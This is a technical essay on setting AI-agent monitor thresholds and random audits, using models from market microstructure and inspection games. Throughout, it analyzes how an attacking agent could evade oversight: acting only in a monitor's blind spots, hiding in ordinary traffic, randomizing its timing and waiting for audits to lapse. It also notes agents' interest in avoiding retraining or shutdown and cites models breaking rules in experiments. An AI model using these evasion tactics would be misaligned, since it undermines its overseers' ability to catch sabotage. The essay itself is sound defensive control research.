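0.001 × 0.145 / (0.001 × 0.145 + 0.999 × 0.99) = 0.000145 / 0.989155 = 0.015%

With the 30% catch rate of the attacker who acts only on the weak group, it is

0.001 × 0.70 / (0.001 × 0.70 + 0.999 × 0.99) = 0.0007 / 0.98971 = 0.071%

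The same calculation is easier to follow with counts. Out of a million actions, 1,000 are attacks.

| | Catch rate 85.5% | Catch rate 30% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks passed | 145 | 700 |
| Harmless actions passed | 989,010 | 989,010 |
| Chance that a passed action is an attack | 0.015% | 0.071% |
| Attacks flagged | 855 | 300 |
| Harmless actions flagged | 9,990 | 9,990 |
| Chance that a flagged action is an attack | 7.9% | 2.9% |

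Both risks for passed actions are small, mostly because attacks are rare. Before the monitor checks an action, the risk is 0.1%. A pass lowers this by about 85% if the monitor catches 85.5% of attacks, but by only about 29% if it catches 30%. An operator who used the higher catch rate when the lower one applied would underestimate the risk of a passed action almost fivefold.

Both columns assume 1,000 attacks. In the three-group example, though, an attacker who becomes selective also makes only a tenth as many attempts. If the base rate falls to 0.01% along with the catch rate, the risk of a passed action falls to 0.007%, about half the risk when the attacker acted indiscriminately. Selectivity raises the risk only when the base rate stays up, for instance because of more attackers or more occasions to attack. Combining one attacker's base rate with another attacker's catch rate gives the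 wrong risk. If attempts make up 0.1% of actions, the operator needs the catch rate on those attempts.

An average over all passed actions also hides which group carries the risk. Suppose harmless work is divided among the three groups roughly as the opportunities are, so that the weak group has 100,000 of the million actions, and the false-alarm rate is 1% in every group. Selective attackers make all 1,000 attempts in the weak group. The monitor passes 700 of those attacks and 98,010 harmless actions, so a passed action in that group has a 0.71% risk of being an attack, or one in 141. The risk in the other two groups is zero. If the attackers had spread their attempts evenly across opportunities, the risk of a passed action in the weak group would have been only 0.07%. The action and the monitor's verdict are the same in both cases, so the tenfold difference comes entirely from how attackers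 choose their opportunities.

The risk of an action, given that someone chose to take it, is a monitor's closest equivalent to an ask price. Before deployment, the operator can calculate this risk for each kind of action an agent might take and decide which kinds to allow.

The kinds of action have to be narrow enough, because an attacker can exploit any distinction that the operator ignores. Nakamura (2026), in *The Privacy Subsidy in Market Microstructure*, calculates the losses of a dealer with a similar problem. Some cryptocurrency exchanges hide the details of orders for privacy, so the dealer must set prices using a blurred record but still has to honor the real trades. In one of Nakamura's models, the dealer sometimes sees a purchase as a sale or the reverse. If a fifth of customers are informed and one direction in ten is wrong, the quotes that fit the blurred record are 0.58 and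 0.42. The spread shrinks from 0.20 to 0.16, and the dealer loses 0.02 per trade on average. A company whose monitor reads only summaries of its agents' actions has a comparable problem, since the full actions take effect even when the summaries omit the important part.

### How ordinary traffic hides an insider

Glosten and Milgrom's customers trade one unit at a time, so the model does not cover how much an informed trader would trade. *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) models this choice with a single insider who knows what an asset is worth and chooses how much to buy or sell. Noise traders place random orders at the same time. The dealers see only the total of all orders, so they cannot tell how much came from the insider. They set the price equal to their best estimate of the asset's value given that total, so they break even on average.

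Let *g* be the gap between the asset's true value and the value that everyone else expects. It follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation *σ*. The noise traders' total order is also normal with mean zero, and its standard deviation is *n*. Suppose that dealers raise the price by *λ* for each unit of the total order. If the insider buys *x* units, the noise cancels out on average, and the price is expected to rise by *λx*. The insider's expected profit is

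*x*(*g* − *λx*)

which is largest when *x* = *g*/(2*λ*). The insider stops there because each further unit would raise the price of all the others. Its strategy is therefore linear. It trades *βg*, where *β* = 1/(2*λ*).

Dealers know this strategy, but they see only *βg* plus noise. The best estimate of *g* from that total is a regression, with the slope

*λ* = *βσ*² / (*β*²*σ*² + *n*²)

Substituting 1/(2*λ*) for *β* and solving gives

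*λ* = *σ*/(2*n*) and *β* = *n*/*σ*.

The insider's order then has a standard deviation of *βσ* = *n*, the same as the noise. Half of the variance in the total order comes from the insider, so seeing the total halves the dealers' uncertainty about the asset's value, measured by its variance. The insider's profit averages *σn*/2.

For example, suppose the asset's value has a standard deviation of 2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 100, and the noise then doubles.

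| | Noise of 100 | Noise of 200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price rise per unit ordered | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Insider's purchase when the asset is worth 2 more than expected | 100 | 200 |
| Expected rise in price from that purchase | 1 | 1 |
| Insider's average profit | 100 | 200 |
| Share of the insider's information that dealers learn | 50% | 50% |

When the noise doubles, the insider trades and earns twice as much, while the price impact of each unit halves. The dealers still learn half of what the insider knows, but only because the insider uses the extra noise as cover to trade more. If it had kept its old strategy, the dealers would have learned only 20%.

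For a monitor, the noise corresponds to ordinary traffic. Suppose an operator watches how much data its agents send out of the company each day and investigates when the total looks unusual. An attacker can steal more data each time if the honest total varies more. Kyle's model suggests that a busy deployment lets the attacker steal more, and that the attacker will do so.

Doubling the traffic does not necessarily double an attacker's room to hide, however, because Kyle measures noise as a standard deviation. If agents act independently, quadrupling their number only doubles the day-to-day variation. An attacker whose theft grew in proportion to that variation would steal twice as much, but its share of the traffic would fall by half, so an operator who reported only the share would see an improvement. If agents get busy at the same time, such as before a deadline, the variation can grow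 as fast as the traffic.

More traffic doesn't make a monitor that scores each action separately less accurate, but it does produce more false alarms, and reviewers may fall behind. If reviewers can read 1,000 flags a day, they can handle a 1% false-alarm rate on 100,000 harmless actions a day, but only a 0.5% rate on 200,000. As traffic grows, the operator has to hire more reviewers, leave flags unread, or raise the threshold and miss more attacks.

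Kyle's insider also cares only about average profit, and Kyle notes that the result about noise would not hold if the insider disliked risk. An agent with future opportunities to protect might likewise use only part of the extra cover. We can reasonably expect more hidden activity in a busier deployment, but the exact doubling depends on the model's assumptions.

### Spreading trades over time

When Kyle's model allows many rounds of trading, the insider spreads its purchases out, because a large early purchase would bring a quick profit but raise the price of every later one. If trading is continuous, the insider's information enters the price at a steady rate, and the price reflects all of it by the end. An attacker with many opportunities has a similar reason to go slowly, since each attempt gives the operator something to notice.

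*Price and information dynamics in financial markets* (Vives, 2009) describes what happens when a few insiders all know the same thing. Each tries to profit before the others do, so their information reaches the price almost at once when trading is frequent. Several attackers who knew of the same blind spot might use it up quickly for the same reason, unless they could coordinate.

Another extension requires the insider to disclose each trade after making it. The dealers could then work out the asset's value from the first disclosure, so the insider adds random trades to disguise the informed ones. This hides part of what it knows, but it earns less in every round than it would without disclosure. The result is mildly encouraging for operators who review actions only afterwards. An attacker can pad its record with harmless actions of the same kind, but these use up opportunities, and the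 review may still reduce what the attacker gains.

Trading happens in fixed rounds in Kyle's model and traders arrive by chance in Glosten and Milgrom's, so the informed trader can't decide when to trade in either. Back and Baruch (2004), in *Information in Securities Markets*, add this choice to Glosten and Milgrom's setting. They find an equilibrium in which the informed trader randomizes its timing, so that informed and uninformed trades both arrive unpredictably. As the uninformed trades become smaller and more frequent, the results approach Kyle's. A capable attacker may likewise leave no pattern in its timing, so a monitor that looks for bursts of suspicious activity could miss it, even if the monitor catches clumsier attackers.

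### How far the comparison with markets holds

The calculation for passed actions uses only Bayes' rule, so it does not depend on any similarity between monitors and markets. The other results depend on how dealers earn money, what they learn afterwards and how they can respond, and operators differ from dealers in all three.

*Asymmetric Information and Bid-Ask Spreads in the Eurocurrency Markets (1987)* explains that a wide spread helps a dealer in two ways. It discourages some informed traders, and it earns money from liquidity traders that offsets the dealer's losses to the informed traders who still trade. A stricter monitor also discourages attackers, but it earns nothing from harmless actions. It flags more harmless actions, and each false alarm takes up a reviewer's time and may delay honest work. So there is no break-even threshold that competition would force on the operator, who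 has to decide how bad a missed attack would be.

It can at least work out how much harm it is accepting. Let *r* be the risk of a passed action. If every harmless action is worth the same, letting passed actions go ahead is worthwhile on average as long as a successful attack does less than (1 − *r*)/*r* times as much harm as a harmless action does good. The limit is about 6,800 times with an 85.5% catch rate and about 1,400 times with a 30% catch rate. For actions in the weak group, when attackers concentrate there, it is only 140 times. An operator who applied the 6,800 figure to everything could let through weak-group actions that are nearly 50 times too dangerous. (For a disaster that no amount of useful work could make up for, the operator needs a cap on the risk itself.)

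Glosten and Milgrom assume that the asset's value eventually becomes public, for example through an earnings announcement, so dealers find out the value of what they bought and sold. Dealers also learn from each trade before then. In the example where a fifth of customers are informed, one purchase moves the ask from 0.6 to about 0.69 and the bid from 0.4 to about 0.50. Dealers learn faster when more of the trading is informed. When informed traders are a fairly small part of the market, doubling their share roughly doubles the spread for a given belief about the asset, but prices then need only about a quarter as many trades to reflect nearly all of the informed traders' information.

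A monitor's estimated catch rate doesn't get corrected in this way, because more attacks in a blind spot just produce more passes, which look like all the other passes. Take the operator whose monitor catches 30% of 1,000 attempts, but who believes that it catches 85.5%. The operator sees 300 attacks, divides by 0.855, and concludes that there were about 351 attempts and that the monitor missed 51. It actually missed 700. A dealer with an equally bad estimate would run out of money, but this operator might take the low estimate of attempts as good news.

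How serious this is depends on whether someone notices the harm. People usually complain when their money is stolen, but a subtle error that an agent inserts into safety research may never be discovered. The operator can also search for missed attacks. OpenAI lists audits of current internal traffic among the ways it evaluates its monitoring, along with red-teaming and tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. Without such a search, an operator should not assume that its estimates improve with experience.

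A dealer who suspects more informed trading can immediately widen the spread, which applies to every informed trade, whatever the trader knows. Lowering a monitor's threshold, by contrast, might catch many more clumsy attacks but do almost nothing in the monitor's blind spots, where an informed attacker would act.

Even for dealers, the remedy has a limit, because liquidity traders may go elsewhere when the spread gets too wide, leaving a higher proportion of informed customers. Glosten and Milgrom include a case in which fewer liquidity traders buy as the ask rises, and none do once it reaches twice the asset's average value. For the asset worth 0 or 1, their break-even equation gives an ask of 1/(2(1 − *m*)), which is 0.625 when a fifth of customers are informed. When half are informed, the ask reaches 1, the most the asset could be worth, and nobody buys. A monitor that obstructs too much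 honest work could similarly drive away honest users and leave a higher share of attackers among those who stay, although a company's own agents cannot leave.

Glosten and Milgrom also point out that a market that closes for this reason tends to stay closed, because without trades dealers learn nothing that would let them offer better prices. They suggest that everyone could be better off if dealers accepted losses on some trades and made up for them on others. An operator that bans a kind of action faces a milder version of this problem. The ban prevents the harm, but the operator can no longer observe how often attackers would have used that action. Where the stakes are low, the operator might learn more by allowing the action and reviewing it closely.

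An insider knows the value of the asset. An attacker knows that its own action is an attack, and it may also know where the monitor is weak. An attacker who doesn't know the monitor's weaknesses is called uninformed, but it still knows that it is attacking. In the dealer's formula, *m* therefore corresponds most closely to the base rate of attacks. An evaluator should not substitute the share of attackers who understand the monitor, because that share affects the catch rate instead.

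Copeland and Galai's option model is a better guide to the value of knowing the monitor. Suppose an attacker gains 1 from a success and loses 1 if the monitor catches it. In the three-group example, it would lose 710 on average by acting on all 1,000 opportunities. Because it can decline to act, it acts only on the 100 weak ones and gains 40 on average. If the monitor caught 85.5% of attempts on every opportunity, acting on all of them would still lose 710 on average, but the option to act would be worthless because every attempt would have an expected loss. Uneven coverage therefore makes a monitor easier to exploit at the same average catch rate, just as wider price swings make a dealer's quotes more costly to offer. This conclusion requires only that the attacker can decline to act, so it holds even without prices or dealers.

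The attacker's knowledge of the weak spots has to be good enough. Some investors reason that random trading should break even, so trading on any information must be profitable. Treynor (1995), in *The Only Game in Town*, explains that they have forgotten the bid-ask spread, which makes random trading lose money on average. An attacker with only a rough idea of the weak spots makes the same mistake if it ignores its cutoff.

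Unlike a dealer, an operator can also make its adversary's knowledge out of date. A dealer's quotes don't change the asset's value, so changing them can't make an insider's information wrong. But suppose an operator replaces its monitor with one that has as many weak spots in unrelated places. The opportunity-weighted catch rate stays at 85.5%, but an attacker who keeps acting on the old weak spots now faces an expected catch rate of 85.5% instead of 30%, until it learns where the new ones are.

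## Set thresholds and random audits when attackers respond

An operator can replace its monitor only occasionally, but from day to day it can adjust the threshold at which the monitor flags an action and the number of random audits. These audits are close reviews of actions chosen at random, regardless of the monitor's output. Operators usually set the threshold by assuming a fixed attack rate. They may get a very different answer if they instead work out how attackers would respond to each possible setting and choose the one with the best result.

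### A threshold for a fixed attack rate

Suppose a review costs $1 and prevents $100 of harm if the action is an attack. Reviewing an action is then worthwhile whenever the chance that it's an attack is above 1%. Decision theory, as the term is used here, assumes that the operator's choices don't affect that chance. The operator should lower the threshold until only 1% of the additional actions it would flag are attacks.

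Where that point lies depends on how fast false alarms rise with the catch rate. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu (2007), in *Assessing the Value of Network Security Technologies*, use a convenient curve for this,

*C* = *F*^*r*

where *C* is the catch rate, *F* is the false-alarm rate and *r* lies between 0 and 1. A lower *r* means a better detector. With a base rate *b*, the operator should stop where the slope of the curve, *rF*^(*r* − 1), equals (1 − *b*)/(99*b*). For a monitor with *r* = 0.25, this gives the following settings.

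| Assumed base rate | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 63% | 15.7% |
| 0.1% | 29% | 0.72% |
| 0.01% | 13.5% | 0.03% |

The rule that an operator should flag less when attacks are rarer is sound for problems like accidental bugs, which don't become more common when nobody is looking for them.

### A threshold for attackers who respond

Suppose the attacker gains 1 if it succeeds and loses 4 if a reviewer catches it, so its cutoff is 20%. If reviewers read every flag, a catch rate just above 20% stops it from acting. On the same curve, that catch rate comes with a false-alarm rate of only 0.16%.

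An operator who assumed a base rate of 1% would flag about 100 times as many harmless actions as necessary. One who assumed 0.01% would catch 13.5% of attempts, which is below the cutoff, so this attacker would act at every opportunity. The two methods agree only if the assumed rate is about one attack in 3,100 actions.

Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2004) compared the two methods for fraud-detection software in *Configuration of Detection Software*. In their model, a firm chooses a point on the detector's curve and decides how often to investigate cases with and without an alarm, and a user then decides whether to commit fraud. They found that firms usually bear lower costs if they allow for the user's response, because settings based on a fixed fraud rate frequently flag too much or too little. But when both sides move at the same time, the fixed-rate method does as well or better if the two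 methods produce similar enough settings.

The fixed-rate method still fails if the operator updates the assumed attack rate. An operator who starts by assuming a 1% attack rate deters the attacker, sees almost no attacks, lowers their estimate and raises the threshold. They can keep doing this until the catch rate falls below the cutoff and the attacks resume.

But Cavusoglu and Raghunathan concede that their preferred method needs the attacker's payoffs, which are difficult to estimate, while the fixed-rate method needs only a probability of fraud, which is easier to obtain. Collins, Xu and Brown (2024) report in *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity* that game theory is popular among researchers but, as far as they know, scarcely used in practice. The difficulty of estimating payoffs may be part of the reason.

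The fixed-rate method has a smaller advantage for AI monitors, since the base rate of sabotage by agents is also hard to estimate. Uncertainty about the attacker's payoffs can still lead to many more false alarms. If the attacker's loss might be as low as 1 instead of 4, the catch rate has to exceed 50%, and the false-alarm rate on this curve rises from 0.16% to 6.25%.

### Whether decision analysis can handle an opponent

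van Binsbergen and Marx (2007), in *Exploring Relations Between Decision Analysis and Game Theory*, thought that this comparison was unfair to decision analysis. A careful analyst would not enter a single fraud rate. The analyst would draw a decision tree in which each setting leads to its own chance of fraud, taken from what the user would do on seeing that setting. They prove that this gives the same answer as game theory when one side moves first, the other side observes the move, and the second side has a single best response to whatever it sees.

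They are right, though the disagreement is mostly about what to call the method. The analyst still has to predict the opponent's response, which requires the same payoffs that Cavusoglu and Raghunathan found hard to estimate. The reply adds a practical format, a table with one row per threshold, each with its own attack rate.

The equivalence weakens when the two sides move at the same time and neither has a fixed best choice. An operator that expects many attacks should audit everything. But then nobody attacks, so it should audit nothing, and then everybody attacks. Van Binsbergen and Marx accept that one pass through a decision tree can't solve such a problem, and that going back and forth between the two sides' trees may never converge.

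A company that monitors AI agents faces both kinds of problem. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu treat the detector's configuration as a long-term choice because changing it takes extensive testing, so attackers can discover it by probing. They treat manual investigation as a choice made at the same time as the attacker's. The operator can therefore use the table to set thresholds, but has to model audits as a game unless it announces them.

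### A game of audits and attacks

Suppose the operator relies on audits alone, without the monitor. An audit costs 1 and always catches an attack, preventing harm of 100.

| | Attacker acts | Attacker does not act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator audits | Operator −1, attacker −4 | Operator −1, attacker 0 |
| Operator does not audit | Operator −100, attacker +1 | Operator 0, attacker 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable, so each side has to randomize. Let *y* be the share of actions that the operator audits. With a cutoff of 20%, the attacker always acts if *y* is below 20% and never acts if *y* is above 20%. It is willing to randomize between acting and not acting only if *y* is exactly 20%.

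Let *x* be the share of actions that are attacks. Auditing an action has a loss of 1, and not auditing it has an average loss of 100*x*. The operator is willing to randomize between the two only when these losses are equal, so *x* = 1%.

Of 1,000 actions, 10 are attacks, and the operator audits 200 of the actions. The audits stop two of the attacks, and the other eight do 800 in harm. The audits add 200, so the operator loses 1,000 in total, the same as if it had audited everything.

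If a harsher penalty raises the attacker's loss from 4 to 9, an audit rate of 10% is enough to keep the attacker indifferent, so the operator audits half as often. The attack rate stays at 1% because it depends on the operator's costs, which the penalty doesn't change. With fewer audits, nine of the ten attacks succeed instead of eight. To lower the attack rate, the operator would have to make audits cheaper. If an audit cost 0.5, the attack rate would be 0.5%.

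This result assumes that the operator cuts audits as soon as they cost more than they save. If a company instead has a fixed team that always audits 15% of actions, raising the attacker's loss when caught from 4 to 9 makes the attacker switch from always acting to never acting.

The 1% is also a share of all the actions that the operator can't tell apart, including those of honest agents. If a tenth of these actions come from agents that would attack if the odds were good enough, those agents attack at a tenth of their opportunities. If fewer than 1% come from such agents, they can all attack every time, because the harm prevented wouldn't justify auditing everyone.

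### Announcing an audit rate and keeping to it

Suppose the operator announces that it will audit 21% of actions and does so. That rate is above the attacker's cutoff, so the attacker never attacks. The operator performs 210 audits per 1,000 actions and suffers no harm.

| | Audits per 1,000 actions | Attacks | Successful attacks | Cost of audits and harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No announcement, loss of 4 | 200 | 10 | 8 | 1,000 |
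| No announcement, loss of 9 | 100 | 10 | 9 | 1,000 |
| Announced rate of 21%, loss of 4 | 210 | 0 | 0 | 210 |
| Announced rate of 11%, loss of 9 | 110 | 0 | 0 | 110 |

Ten more audits cut the total cost by almost four fifths. A harsher penalty now helps too, because it lowers the audit rate the operator has to promise. Van Binsbergen and Marx find the same effect between a firm and a worker, who stops shirking if the firm can commit to inspecting slightly more often than in the game without commitment.

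At exactly 20% the attacker is indifferent, and any higher rate deters it, so there is no smallest rate that works. Van Binsbergen and Marx criticize the earlier paper's reasoning on this point and conclude that, in equilibrium, the firm sets its rate exactly at the cutoff and the user still refrains. An operator shouldn't count on an indifferent attacker to refrain, so it should set the rate above 20%, by a margin that depends on how well it knows the attacker's payoffs.

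The promise to audit is hard to keep once it has deterred attackers, because every audit then costs 1 and finds nothing, so a manager looking for savings has a reason to cut them. An attacker who expects the audits to lapse has reason to wait. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) describes an inspector who commits by using a "roulette wheel" or another device whose probabilities others can verify. A company could have an outside party draw the sample, or publish how many audits it completed. Commitment can also make auditing worthwhile when attackers are too rare to justify it otherwise. Auditing about 20% of actions costs 0.2 per action, so committing to that rate is worthwhile if more than 0.2% of actions come from agents that would otherwise attack.

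Real inspections also produce false alarms, which make an announced procedure less clear-cut. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) find that, under reasonable assumptions, the other side still complies when inspectors announce such procedures in advance.

Commitment matters even more for audits that come too late to prevent the harm. Such an audit only lowers the operator's payoff by 1, so an operator deciding case by case would never carry it out. The attacker also keeps its gain even when caught, which raises the audit rate needed to deter it from 20% to 25%. *Timely inspection and deterrence* accounts for delay by adding to the game a critical time within which the inspector must detect a violation to meet the aims of the agreement.

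### Combining audits with a monitor

A monitor lets reviewers concentrate on suspicious actions. Whether this helps depends on the catch rate. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu derive the equilibrium for a firm that has a detector and chooses what share of flagged and unflagged cases to investigate. Their formulas give these results for the costs above and the monitor with *r* = 0.25, when the firm does not commit to a review rate.

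| Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Flagged actions reviewed | Unflagged actions reviewed | Attack rate | Cost per 1,000 actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No monitor | – | – | 20% | 1% | 1,000 |
| 13.5% | 0.03% | 100% | 7.5% | 1.15% | 1,000 |
| 20% | 0.16% | 100% | 0% | 0.008% | 8 |
| 63% | 15.7% | 32% | 0% | 0.25% | 252 |

In every row, the attacker faces a 20% chance that someone reviews its attack. The monitor that catches 13.5% of attacks can't reach 20% through flags alone, so reviewers must also check some unflagged actions. But actions the monitor doesn't flag look safer, so reviewers will check them only if attacks are more common than before. The attack rate therefore rises, and the monitor doesn't save the operator anything.

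The monitor with a catch rate of 63%, by contrast, flags so much harmless work that reviewing every flag isn't worthwhile. A published catch rate of 63% wouldn't show that reviewers read only a third of the flags. The best setting is at the attacker's cutoff. *The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture* similarly concludes that a firm gains from a detector only if its detection rate exceeds a critical value set by the attacker's benefits and costs, and that the gain comes more from deterring attackers than from catching them.

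The very low cost at 20% does not justify running a monitor that misses four attacks in five. In the model, every attack is equally likely to be flagged. An informed attacker would look for attacks that this monitor almost never flags, and the catch rate for those is close to zero.

Random audits are useful here because the attacker can't learn which actions they will cover. If the monitor catches an attempt with probability *c* and reviewers audit a share *y* of the actions it passes, the total chance of detection is

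*c* + (1 − *c*)*y*

assuming they also read every flag. In the three-group example, the weak group has *c* = 0.30. An attacker with a cutoff of 0.5 stops acting there once *y* exceeds 0.2/0.7, or about 29%. If the operator knows which actions belong to the weak group, it can confine these audits to a tenth of the work. If it doesn't, it has to audit 29% of everything that the monitor passes, or accept that this attacker will find the gap.

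One reason to audit every kind of action at least sometimes is that the operator could be wrong about where the gaps are. *Network Inspection for Detecting Strategic Attacks* (Dahan, Sela and Amin, 2017) studies a defender with a few movable detectors, such as gas leak detectors, and an attacker who can strike several parts of a network. In equilibrium both sides randomize, and every part has some chance of inspection. Up to a limit, the best inspection plan doesn't depend on how many attacks the attacker can make. In this model a part of the network with no detector nearby has no protection at all, but audits add less where a monitor already catches 95% of attempts.

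### When to inspect

*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to arms-control problems of the 1960s, when inspectors could make only a limited number of visits and had to decide how to spread them over time. In a classic model by Dresher, an inspector has fewer inspections than periods, and the other side can count the visits as they happen.

Take one inspection over *n* periods, against an attacker who must act exactly once. Let *V*(*n*) be the chance of capture with *n* periods left. If the inspector inspects now with probability *p*, an attacker who acts now is caught with probability *p*. An attacker who waits is safe for good if the inspection happens now, and otherwise faces *V*(*n* − 1). The inspector does best by making these equal:

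*p* = (1 − *p*)*V*(*n* − 1)

so that

*V*(*n*) = *V*(*n* − 1) / (1 + *V*(*n* − 1)).

With one period left, capture is certain, so *V*(1) = 1, and the formula then gives *V*(*n*) = 1/*n*. The inspector picks one of the *n* periods at random, with equal chances. An attacker who chooses a period in advance is caught if the inspector chose the same one. An attacker who waits to see the inspection first is caught only if it falls in the last period. Both have a 1/*n* chance of capture, so the attacker gains nothing by watching the inspector. With *m* inspections, the chance is *m*/*n*.

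Watching does help an attacker who is free not to act and who faces a penalty. Von Stengel also solves this version. If there is one inspection in *n* periods and an attacker who is caught loses *L* times the gain from a successful attack, the inspector should inspect in each of the first *n* − 1 periods with probability 1/(*n* + *L*) and in the last with probability (1 + *L*)/(*n* + *L*). For five periods and a loss of 4, that is 1/9 for each of the first four periods and 5/9 for the last. If the inspector commits to this plan, the attacker does not act while the inspection is still to come. In this example, the inspection comes before the last period with probability 4/9, and the attacker then acts with no risk of being caught.

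Auditing each of the five periods independently with a probability of just over 20% would require about the same number of audits on average, and would deter this attacker in every period, because an audit in one period doesn't change the chance of an audit in the next. The fixed plan is weaker because the attacker can see when the inspections have run out. A team that audits 50 transcripts a week and usually finishes by Thursday has the same weakness if its agents can tell when it has finished. It could hide which transcripts it has audited, or vary the weekly number. As an extension of the model, von Stengel suggests replacing the fixed number of inspections with an overall frequency and a public randomizing device.

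The inspector usually doesn't know whether a violation has already succeeded. von Stengel shows that the inspector doesn't need to know if the penalty for each violation is proportional to its reward. The best inspection plan is then the same regardless of how many violations the attacker intends or how their rewards vary. A company that punishes large and small violations equally can't rely on this result.

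### Improvements that deter nobody

The same reasoning shows which improvements to a monitor are worth making. In the three-group example, raising the best-covered group to 0.99 lifts the opportunity-weighted catch rate to 88.3% but does nothing against an attacker with a cutoff of 0.5, who never acts in that group. Raising the weak group from 0.30 to 0.60 lifts the rate about as much, to 88.5%, and stops this attacker from acting at all.

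| Monitor | Opportunity-weighted catch rate | Attempts | Expected misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 85.5% | 100 | 70 |
| Strong group raised to 0.99 | 88.3% | 100 | 70 |
| Weak group raised to 0.49 | 87.4% | 100 | 51 |
| Weak group raised to 0.60 | 88.5% | 0 | 0 |
| All groups at 0.55 | 55% | 0 | 0 |

Raising the weak group to 0.49 stops 19 more attacks. Raising it slightly further, past the cutoff, eliminates the remaining 51 successful attacks at once. An engineering team that measured itself by the opportunity-weighted rate would have little reason to prefer improving one group over the other, and would probably choose the strong group if its attacks were easier to find and train on.

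In the last row, the most extreme case, a monitor that catches 55% of attempts everywhere deters this attacker completely, though its opportunity-weighted rate is 30 points below the original's. Choosing this monitor would be reckless if the cutoff were uncertain. An attacker with a loss of only 0.1 has a cutoff of 0.91, so it would act on all 1,000 opportunities and succeed 450 times, compared with 110 times against the original monitor. Raising the weak group's catch rate to 0.60 is much safer because it also reduces the second attacker's successes, from 110 to 80.

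Deterred attackers may also go elsewhere. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu say one limit of their model is that it leaves out hackers who switch to a less protected firm. Similarly, an agent that stops tampering with configuration files might look for a kind of action that nobody thought to include in the three groups.

### What deterrence requires of an AI agent

All these results take the attacker's loss as given. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu warn that a detector may be worth less in practice if the penalty is hard to enforce. Cavusoglu, Raghunathan and Mishra (2002), in *Optimal Design of Information Technology Security Architecture*, similarly stress that security controls work within a legal framework of punishment. That framework applies, at least in principle, to a criminal who misuses a model. Any consequences for an AI agent have to come from the company that runs it, because the agent isn't subject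 to legal punishment.

Blocking an action is not enough to deter an agent. If a real-time monitor stops an attack and the agent continues, the loss is zero and the cutoff is 100%, so the agent has no reason not to try every attack. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu likewise distinguish firewalls, which turn intruders away without punishing them, from detectors that lead to an investigation, and in their model only the detectors deter intruders.

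Audits deter an agent only if it expects them. People can learn how likely detection is from their own arrests and escapes, but an agent that starts each task without memory of earlier ones has to learn it from its instructions, its training or documents it comes across. It also has to believe what it reads. Announcing a low audit rate might even be worse than saying nothing. In Okamoto and colleagues' purchasing experiment, mentioning an unlikely audit and a fine made Gemini 3 Flash break the rule more often.

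The agent must also care about what happens after it is caught. Retraining or shutdown matters little to an agent that wants only to finish the current task, but may matter a great deal to one with aims beyond the task, since it would lose the chance to pursue them. If so, the agents people worry about most could be the easiest to deter, though they would also have the most reason to wait for a gap in the audits.

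An operator can test how an agent responds to audits by telling it that the audit rate is 0%, 10%, 20% or 50%, giving it chances to break a rule, and recording how often it does. If violations fall sharply at some rate, that is a rough estimate of the audit rate needed to deter the agent. The agent might recognize the test and behave well throughout, so a low violation rate at every setting would be harder to interpret than a high one.

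If an agent ignores audits, as Gemini 3.6 Flash did in Ozer and Nti's coding tests, its attack rate is fixed and the decision-theoretic threshold is the right one. Audits would still catch some of its attacks and provide data on the base rate, but they wouldn't deter it. An operator who doesn't know which kind of agent they have can calculate both thresholds and use whichever flags more. With the monitor above and a base rate of 0.1%, that gives a catch rate of 29%, though 20% would be enough for an agent that responds to the odds.

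## Estimate how often attacks are attempted

The threshold for agents that ignore the odds and the risk of a passed action both depend on the base rate, but an operator can't work out the base rate from the monitor's flags alone. The number of attacks caught is the number attempted multiplied by the catch rate, so different numbers of attempts can produce the same count. For example, 600 confirmed attacks among the flags on a million actions could mean about 700 attempts if the monitor catches 85.5% of attacks, or 2,000 if it catches 30%.

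Tax authorities, company auditors and anti-doping agencies have the same problem, because they see only the cheating they detect. Researchers in these fields have found several ways to estimate the rest, all of which need evidence beyond routine detections.

### Correcting the flag rate

Medical statisticians estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test with a correction usually named after Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. (*Enhanced Inference for Finite Population Sampling-Based Prevalence Estimation with Misclassification Errors* (2023) also credits an earlier paper by Levy and Kass.) Let *p* be the share of actions that the monitor flags. Its flags are a mixture of attacks and false alarms, so

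*p* = *bC* + (1 − *b*)*F*

where *b*, *C* and *F* are the base rate, catch rate and false-alarm rate as before. Solving for the base rate gives

*b* = (*p* − *F*) / (*C* − *F*).

Suppose that 0.2% of actions are attacks and that the monitor flags 1% of harmless actions. The attackers know its weak spots, so it catches only 30% of attempts. It then flags

0.002 × 0.30 + 0.998 × 0.01 = 1.058%

of all actions. An analyst who knows that the catch rate is 30% recovers the true base rate, since 0.00058/0.29 = 0.2%. An analyst who trusts a published catch rate of 85.5% calculates

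(0.01058 − 0.01) / (0.855 − 0.01) = 0.069%

which is about a third of the truth. Nothing in the flag rate would alert the analyst to the mistake, because each row of this table fits it equally well.

| Assumed catch rate | Base rate inferred | Missed attacks per million actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 85.5% | 0.069% | 100 |
| 50% | 0.12% | 590 |
| 30% | 0.20% | 1,400 |
| 10% | 0.64% | 5,800 |

The estimate is even more sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the analyst has the right catch rate but puts the false-alarm rate at 0.9% instead of 1%, the estimated base rate jumps to 0.54%. With a false-alarm rate of 1.1%, it becomes −0.15%, which is impossible. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that the formula gives a negative answer whenever the flag rate is below the false-alarm rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies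 the correction to an AI judge that decides whether pairs of items are similar, sets negative estimates to zero. An operator who did that might report that there were no attacks because of a poor estimate of the false-alarm rate.

That judge's false-alarm rate came from 94 dissimilar pairs, three of which it got wrong. That sample is far too small for estimating how often rare attacks are attempted. In the example above, attacks raise the flag rate by only 0.058 percentage points over the false-alarm rate. To reduce the margin of error to that size, an operator would need about 113,000 actions already known to be harmless.

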